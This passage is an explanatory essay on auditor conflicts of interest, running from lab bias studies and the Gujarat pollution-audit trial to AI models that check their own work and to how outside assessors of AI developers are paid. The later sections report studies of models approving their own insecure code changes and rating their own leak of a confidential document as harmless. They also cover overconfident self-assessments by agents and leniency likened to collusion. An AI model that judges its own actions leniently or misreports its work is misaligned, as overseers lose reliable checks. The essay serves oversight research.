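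Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. An adviser who has warned the client may feel freer to exaggerate, or may exaggerate to offset how much they expect the client to discount the advice. Suppose an adviser tells a client that a $100 item is worth $120, and the client believes it. If disclosure leads the adviser to say $140 and the client to subtract $10, the client's estimate becomes $130, which is further from the truth than before.

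### Small stakes and missing safeguards

A participant who misvalued the company lost a chance to earn $3, whereas an auditor can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, and a second partner reviews the auditor's work. Moore and colleagues accept that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud. They cite King (2002), *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, among the researchers who think outside accountability could offset the pressure to please clients.

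The studies with professionals answer part of this objection. For both the auditors and the forensic experts, the effect of their role was unrelated to how long they had practised, and the forensic experts believed the case was real. But the auditors knew their cases were hypothetical, and neither study tested whether liability or a reviewer would have reduced the bias. A field experiment in Gujarat that changed working auditors' incentives is better suited to that question.

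Laboratory experiments measure bias in judgement without most of the usual safeguards, while studies of real audits measure the bias that remains with those safeguards in place. So the laboratory bias could be real even though DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between fees and going-concern warnings.

In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the SEC to forget about "better training or stronger sanctions" and eliminate the conflicts themselves. Later evidence on PCAOB inspections counts against that sweeping conclusion, because audits improved while companies still chose and paid their auditors. Unconscious bias may still have been part of the problem, because an auditor who expects an inspection has to gather more evidence and write down the reasoning, which could correct honest mistakes as well as deter dishonesty.

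Moore, Tetlock and colleagues offer another explanation, based on earlier research into accountability. People who answer to an audience whose preferences they know tend to look for reasons to agree with it. They reason more self-critically when they respect the audience's expertise and cannot easily guess its views. An auditor can usually guess what a client wants to hear, but has more difficulty guessing which judgement an inspector will question.

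## The Gujarat field experiment with assigned auditors

In 2009 and 2010, four economists and a regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat ran a trial with working auditors. Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, these auditors had licences and clients to lose. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the trial changed who chose and paid the firms that measured pollution at industrial plants. Here the plant is the preparer and the auditor is the checker. Under the new terms, auditors were far less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

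### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

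The court knew that this arrangement created a conflict of interest, and the scheme included several safeguards:

- Each four-person audit team needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years.
- A team could audit at most 15 plants a year.
- An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.
- A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and its reports for other plants would become void.

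Gujarat's rules already included compulsory rotation and a severe penalty. But the board considered the reports too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them, so an auditor who made up readings ran little risk of being caught. Under the deterrence condition from the economic models, even a large penalty has little effect when that risk is close to zero.

Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), and auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably charged so little because they did not take all the measurements.

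### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new system, and the other 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This was meant to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
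3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. These backchecks were unannounced, usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks.

Auditors knew about the backchecks from the start. The first year had no stated penalty for a poor result, although an auditor might have expected to lose its place in the scheme.

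Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

### The pay formula

The formula first gave each pollutant a score:

score = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

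It then averaged the scores for six measures of water pollution and, separately, for three air pollutants. The auditor's overall score was the average of those two figures. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average, and a negative score meant they were too low.

One of the water measures is biochemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much organic waste the water contains. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre. Suppose an auditor reports 28 and the backcheck finds 231. The standard deviation at plants whose waste water got no further treatment was 203, so the score is (28 − 231) / 203, or −1.0. If the other five water scores add up to −0.8, the water average is −1.8 / 6, or −0.3. If the air average is −0.4, the overall score is −0.35, so the auditor's readings are on average about a third of a standard deviation too low.

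The researchers then ranked the auditors. If three-quarters of the others did better, the auditor in the example would be in the lowest tier.

| Accuracy | Share of auditors | Pay per audit |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate half | 50% | 52,500 rupees |
| Next quarter | 25% | 40,000 rupees |
| Least accurate quarter | 25% | 35,000 rupees |

If each auditor does the same number of audits, the average payment is 0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000 rupees. The bonus therefore rewarded accuracy without raising the total cost.

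Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this formula, so an auditor who reported one water pollutant far too low and another equally far too high could score zero. The score is therefore a better measure of leniency than of accuracy. But the cancellation also protects honest auditors, whose random errors should largely offset each other over many readings.

The bonus was also too small to make a single honest audit more profitable than a fabricated one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees. An honest auditor in the top tier would have 26,500 rupees left, while one who invented the readings and ended up in the lowest tier would keep all 35,000. On these average figures, auditors who started measuring properly must have had another reason, such as fear of losing future work or their certification.

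### How far the reports were from the truth

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, while the backchecks found only 19% there. A reading in that band makes a plant appear compliant without being low enough to raise suspicion.

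The backchecks did not show the same cluster of readings just below the limit, as they would have if plants had deliberately cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. They also showed more very clean plants than the auditors reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

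Across all pollutants, 56% of backcheck readings were within the legal limits, compared with 85% of the auditors' readings. Auditors had therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Plants may have caused some of the difference, because they knew when the auditor would visit and could run their pollution controls that day. That would not explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, or why audits were so cheap.

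The new system cut the gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors' readings had been 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and about 70% of that bias disappeared. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while the backchecks found only 14% there.

About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, even though the board could close them for it. If the plants that filed differed between the two systems, the comparison would be misleading. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the plants that filed to resemble the whole sample, the rate of false reports still fell by 19 percentage points.

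The results also suggest that auditors had become more accurate as well as stricter. Auditors under the new system reported more illegal particulate readings but also more very low ones, which would be unlikely if they had simply raised every reading. The spread of their readings was also much closer to the spread in the backchecks.

### The same auditors under both systems

Audit firms volunteered for the new system, which paid better than the old one. If all the volunteers had been careful firms, the reports would have improved even without the new terms changing any firm's behaviour.

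However, firms with spare capacity could keep working for plants under the old system. Nine of the 42 firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of the 34 did in the second. These firms reported readings within the legal limit 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the selection of better auditors does not seem to explain the result.

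The same firm reported truthfully more often when the plant had not chosen it, did not pay it and might receive a backcheck. This also counts against the explanations that auditors did better work because they had more money or because they knew researchers were studying them, since either should have improved their reports at both kinds of plant.

This evidence is less conclusive when measured by the gap between each audit reading and its backcheck. The gap still narrowed for audit firms that worked under both systems, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), partly because there were far fewer backchecks than audit reports. The audit reports alone cannot separate more honest reporting from a change in the plants' actual pollution. But plants in the new system were becoming cleaner, which would make the improvement in honesty look smaller than it was.

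The trial does not settle the laboratory debate about unconscious bias. The new system clearly made auditors less likely to knowingly invent readings, but measuring pollution leaves less room for sincere misjudgement than estimating a company's value or the danger an offender poses.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, with a wide margin of error that ran from almost no reduction to about 0.4. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, with no significant change in air pollution. It was also partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11, though they give good reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

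The reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit. If the regulator had ignored honest reports, plants would have had little reason to change.

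Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and the cost of reducing pollution includes only equipment.

### Four measures in one package

The main limitation is that every plant in the new system got all four measures, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing all 16 combinations would have left only about 30 plants in each group, too few for useful estimates.

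Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depended on one another:

| Measure used alone | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| A higher fee | The auditor can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant |
| A fixed fee from a central pool | The plant can still choose a lenient auditor and pay it on the side |
| Backchecks | A reputation for leniency still wins business |
| Random assignment | The fee may not cover the cost of measuring |

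This argument is plausible, but the trial did not test it. An earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which the paper cites, gives it some support. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Vehicle emissions tests provide some evidence on fixing the fee while letting customers choose the checker. Drivers choose which garage tests their car, so a garage that fails it may lose a customer. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in a market with restricted prices. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Some garages seem to have competed on leniency because they could not compete freely on price. The study was not an experiment, and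 areas with many garages may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a fixed fee does little good if the customer can still choose the checker.

The Gujarat trial offers hints about two of the measures. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no such jump under the old system. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but at about the same time, auditors also learned their first-year scores and a new random draw assigned them to plants.

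Late in the trial, auditors who had recently been backchecked at one plant under the old system also reported more accurately at other plants under that system, probably because they realised that backchecks could happen there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it fits the favourable studies of PCAOB inspections. Re-inspection alone can therefore work in some markets, perhaps where a bad result has worse consequences for the auditor than it did in Gujarat.

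The old system was also so bad that almost any real check would have improved it, so a market where most auditors already do the work has less to gain. Duflo and colleagues add that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so assignments longer than a year might suit them better. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might start colluding with the people who backcheck their work over a longer period.

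### Adoption without the backchecks

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the trial, reports that random assignment and fixed fees began in January 2015. It also reports that the board had approved on-site rechecks by academic auditors but had not introduced them by 2019, and that board officials were reading through the reports instead. A former official told 3ie that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up".

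J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors automatically, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. The trial's economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, and its account has little about the missing backchecks. Random assignment did continue for some years, since an order in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) announces another random allocation of auditors for 2020–21.

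If Duflo and colleagues are right that the measures depend on one another, assigning auditors without backchecks should work less well than the full package. No later trial has tested this in Gujarat, but *Other important issues*, a chapter by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India in a 2022 review, gives some reason for concern. The Comptroller examined pollution audit reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. The reports' figures for chimney gases did not match those from the board's inspections or, where plants had them, from continuous monitors. The board had also not asked the plants' auditors about missing data on total emissions.

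The review does not report whether the auditors' figures were too low, and honest readings taken on different days can differ. It also covered large plants such as power stations and refineries, unlike the small and medium-sized plants in the trial. Still, backchecks would have helped show which figures were right.

A staff shortage may be one reason the board never introduced them. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, but the number of samples it analysed each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542. 3ie suggests that resistance from existing auditors may also have contributed.

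More frequent government inspections, which the same researchers tested in a parallel trial in Gujarat, do not seem to be a cheap substitute. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the extra inspections improved compliance modestly but at a high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

A later trial in Surat used continuous monitors instead of occasional visits. J-PAL reports that plants required to trade permits for particulate emissions polluted 20% to 30% less than plants under the usual rules. Both groups had monitors, so this result shows the effect of the permit market, not of better measurement.

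Other states were slower to act. In a circular, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) offered to exempt moderately polluting plants from routine inspections if they submitted a yearly report from an auditor the board had picked at random. Andhra Pradesh also considered the Gujarat model, but 3ie found that neither state had changed its system by 2019. Neither had an existing body of pollution auditors to build on.

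India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to judge their own earlier work. The rules leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines. An official agency must monitor the auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include a fixed rate of backchecks.

The rules are also unclear about who chooses the auditor. One rule requires random assignment, but another lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the project's owner) among an auditor's duties. If owners can use such an audit to show compliance with the law, they could again choose their own auditor. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could also undermine the auditors' credibility.

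## Tests of AI models that check their own work

India's new rules forbid environmental auditors from judging their own earlier work. Developers of AI systems often let a model do this because it is cheap. For example, a coding agent changes a program, and the same model then decides whether the change is safe to use. Nobody pays the model for a favourable verdict, but it may still be biased. The laboratory participants on a flat fee favoured their own side even though they gained nothing by it.

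Tests show that even an unpaid AI checker can favour the preparer. Some of this leniency depends on how the developer presents the work to the checker, which is easy to change. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the preparer is harder to deal with.

### The same action in a fresh conversation

Self-attribution bias is the tendency of a model to rate an action more favourably when it appears as the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by asking ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions such as code changes. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, as if it came from somewhere else. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own message, and the model rated it either in that same message or when the user asked afterwards.

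In one test, models wrote fixes for real software faults and rated each fix for correctness. The software's test suite then showed which fixes worked. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones. Like the earlier comparison of invented bond ratings, it takes pairs of one working and one faulty fix and gives the share in which the working fix has the higher rating, counting ties as half. A perfect checker scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

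The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated a fix in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own fix in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. When rating in the same reply, the model misordered about 11 in 100 pairs of one working and one faulty fix, compared with about one in 100 in a fresh conversation. Self-rating raised the ratings of faulty fixes more than those of working ones, so it made the model less accurate as well as more lenient. These figures come from a single setting, and the paper does not make clear whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 produced the self-ratings.

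In another test, Khullar and colleagues planted requests for unsafe shortcuts in code comments and kept only the cases in which the model followed them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the insecure change when it was presented as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction, with the model's own action rated riskier, were five to ten times less common.

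Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Results were less consistent for essays that the models had not written, and several models judged an essay more harshly when it was presented as their own.

### Why ordinary tests miss the bias

Naming the author had little effect on ratings. When the action was in the user's turn, a model's average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Ratings shifted much more when the action was in the model's own turn.

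A test that only changes the author's name can therefore miss the problem. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a self-preference evaluation. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that report, telling Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed that model's ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. The label had little effect on the newer models, but this does not show how they rate an action they have just taken.

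Tests on pre-written examples can also make a checker look better than it is. In the code tests, the bias was strongest when a model rated what it had just produced, and it often disappeared when researchers inserted another model's fix into the checker's own turn. The AUROC for those inserted fixes stayed at 0.99. Developers often test a checker on a fixed set of examples, so they may see only the better figure.

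The invented ratings below show what could happen if a developer uses such a test to decide that any fix rated 7 or higher may go ahead.

| Fixes rated | Working fixes | Faulty fixes | Faulty fixes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written examples | 8, 8, 9, 9 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0 of 4 |
| The model's own fixes | 8, 9, 9, 9 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 2 of 4 |

The AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.97, but half of the faulty fixes now pass. Raising the cut-off to 9 would stop all the faulty fixes but also reject one working fix. The developer would know to raise it only after testing the model on its own work.

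The simplest remedy is to present the action in a new conversation and ask the model to judge it there. This takes more computing than a follow-up question because the model has to process the action and its context again. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long real projects is unknown. They also note that the leniency resembles collusion between AI systems, though the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming. Such leniency is therefore weak evidence that a model intends to deceive.

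### Self-preference and hard questions

Self-preference is a separate effect, in which a model comparing two answers chooses its own more often than it should. According to Khullar and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to self-preference. In the same year, Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity. Models gave higher scores to text that was easy for them to predict, as their own text is.

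A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared a model's scores for its own answers with independent judgements of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusted for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

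Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this adjustment is not enough. Suppose a model gets a maths question wrong and then, as judge, prefers its wrong answer to a correct one 50% of the time. If it also prefers another model's wrong answer to the correct one 45% of the time, only five percentage points are due to self-preference. The rest arises because the model cannot mark a question it cannot solve.

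Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded the control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. No excess remained for GPT-4's news summaries, a setting taken from the 2024 work. Some larger models still favoured their own output. Qwen2.5-72B initially gave its own wrong maths answers a 54% chance of winning, and 20 percentage points of that remained after the control, although this figure comes from only 20 questions.

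A reviewer that cannot see a fault does as much damage as one that favours its own work, but the two problems need different remedies. Hiding who wrote the work or starting a fresh conversation might remove favouritism, but it would not help a model recognise a mistake that it would have made itself.

Using another model from the same family may not remove the favouritism either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of freely downloadable models, and no model judged its own text. In all four families, the judge chose its own family's answers more often than judges from other families did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. For example, the Yi judge chose Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the other judges.

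Comparing how one judge treated its own model family and other families would have been misleading. On that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, largely because Qwen's answers were better. Adjusting for how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which again suggests that familiar text mattered, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity caused the effect.

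Answer order was a bigger problem than model family. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The models tested were fairly old, so newer ones may behave differently.

### How shared errors weaken a second check

A checker is most useful when it catches faults that the preparer misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, express the chance that both miss a fault as

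P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

where pA and pB are the chances that the preparer and the checker miss it, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the two chances simply multiply. The second term is the extra overlap. When each misses 20% of faults, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the preparer's missed faults that the checker catches |
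|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% |

In the middle row, the checker still catches 80% of all faults, but it catches only 40% of the faults that the preparer missed, because the preparer has already avoided many of the ones it can catch. A weaker checker with independent errors could do better. Even if it missed 40% of all faults, twice as many as before, the share missed by both would be only 0.08.

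Adding checkers has a similar limit. Survey statisticians use this formula for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers count as 1.5 and nine count as 1.8. However many join, the number never reaches 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models classified the relationship between the sentences in each pair, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in 11.

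Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little, because pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still did better than any single judge.

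If one objection is enough to stop a plan, the effective number can also understate how many faults a large panel would catch. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that panels with the same correlation between pairs of reviewers can miss very different shares of faults. In their example, each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If no reviewer can catch certain faults, all nine members of a panel could miss the same 4.6%, almost as many as two reviewers would both miss. If faults vary gradually in difficulty, all nine would miss only 0.9%. Telling these cases apart requires tests with three or more reviewers. A panel that stops a plan after any objection will also reject more good plans.

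### Grading independence on three scales

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit separately on who controls the checker, which components it shares with the preparer, and who could have altered its evidence:

| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The agent or its operators | Another team in the same reporting line | An outside firm that the assessed party pays | A third party appoints and pays the checker |
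| Shared components | Same model version, prompts and tools | Different version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Different model family, supplier and tools | No shared trained model, or fixed checks that anyone can rerun |
| Evidence | The agent's own account | The AI provider's logs | Signed records that outsiders witness | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator that uses the preparer's model and relies on the preparer's own account gets 0, however independent its staff are. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved approval needs only one weak point to get it.

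Reliable evidence can still be incomplete. In the retailer's database move, a signed log could accurately record every change the web shop made but omit those the accounting program made. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore also want each important record to include a description of what it covers and leaves out.

They calculate that an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, even for faults that left a trace in the logs. That figure is not a measurement. It depends on these assumptions:

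- An AI system misses 10% of faults.
- When the checker uses the same model family, 90% of its misses come from components it shares with the preparer.
- An internal team reports 60% of what it finds.

Other plausible values for the last two assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that 46% of misses come from shared causes when the checker uses a different family and supplier. They derived this figure from Kohli's panel, which classified sentences and did no auditing. For the highest grade, they took a figure of 5% from an engineering standard for safety electronics.

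Under these assumptions, whether reviewers use a different AI model matters more than whether they work for a different employer. An internal team with different AI components and tamper-proof records would find and report at least 51.6% of each type of fault, compared with 8.9% for an outside firm using the preparer's model family. The direction of this difference is plausible, but the percentages depend on the assumptions and are not measured detection rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in agents to measure the actual rates.

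### Declared estimates against results

Plan annotations are predictions, so they call for a different test. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It could read the code but not run the tests. The average estimates after the work were far too high:

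| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished fix did not clearly improve the models' predictions. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it, and the differences were not statistically significant. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

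GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were too optimistic no matter which model wrote the fix, so self-preference does not explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own fixes higher estimates than other models' fixes, but Gemini 3 Pro also gave higher estimates to GPT's.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the estimating agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This brought the estimates closer to the actual success rates, but GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for working and faulty fixes, so it became no better at telling them apart. Estimates from Gemini and Claude fell more for faulty fixes, which suggests that these models did get somewhat better at it, although the sample was too small to be sure.

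Two other studies give weaker evidence in the same direction. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often repeating a data analysis would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and the actual frequency was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they did not. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a research agent that called its system strong when the system's average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method. This is a single case, so it cannot show how common such errors are.

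These three studies tested predictions of success or the stability of a result. None compared an agent's declared resource budget or listed assumptions with what happened. An agent that is too optimistic about finishing a task may also underestimate the downtime, but the studies do not establish that.

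## How outside assessors of AI companies are chosen and paid

Hiring an outside assessor avoids some of the problems of letting an AI model check its own work. But the developer usually decides who assesses its models and how much they see, which gives it much of the power that Enron had over Andersen. Most reform proposals borrow from financial auditing, and several would still let the developer choose and pay its assessor.

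### What assessors depend on now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. ("Frontier" systems are those no more than a year behind the best.) When a developer allows deeper access, it negotiates a separate contract whose terms the public rarely sees. It can also substantially influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. A developer could therefore shop for a favourable assessment, as bond issuers did with ratings.

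A developer can also support an assessor without paying a fee. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so it may have had the same blind spots as the system under investigation. Neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong, and without the credits the investigation might have been much less thorough.

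Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An assessor like METR may fear losing future access to the companies, rather than the future fees that DeAngelo's auditors feared losing. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing access to one would hurt even an assessor that charges nothing.

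Assessors may have personal ties to developers too. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some assessors come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell, while others may hope for a job at a company they assess. High pay makes these jobs very attractive. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of US professors in economics, philosophy or political science.

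### Rules borrowed from financial audit

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers. They are less definite about payment, calling only for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

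Brundage and colleagues have some stake in wider use of audits. Three of them work at METR, and others work at the product-testing company UL Solutions and at the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain from it. They are still fairly candid about the limits of current practice. They grade assessments on four "AI Assurance Levels", and the best assessments today reach level 1. At level 2, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

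A higher level means the auditor has better evidence, but the auditor could still misjudge it. Andersen, for example, had deep access to Enron but approved the Raptors.

Other parts of the proposal address problems that appeared in ratings and audits. Auditors would choose their own tests and protect them from gaming, which was a problem in credit ratings because bankers could run the rating agencies' software on a draft CDO. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they stopped being true, because a developer may change its model within days of an assessment. A financial audit, by contrast, covers a year that has already ended.

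Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This recommendation has the best evidence, since several studies found that PCAOB inspections improved audits. But the PCAOB can open individual audit files and judge them against settled standards. Standards for AI audits are still early, so an inspector would find it harder to say that an auditor had done poor work.

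### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed a proposal called "regulatory markets", in which the government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations that compete to certify developers. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system. Supporters believe that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

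AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. The evidence on credit ratings supports this objection, since Moody's and S&P inflated their ratings more as their competitor Fitch grew. Verifiers competing for developers' business would have the same reason to be lenient. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would first need some way to re-inspect the verifier's work and detect the leniency.

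Two of the schemes that the essay criticises are at different stages:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut has enacted a pilot lasting several years, in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.

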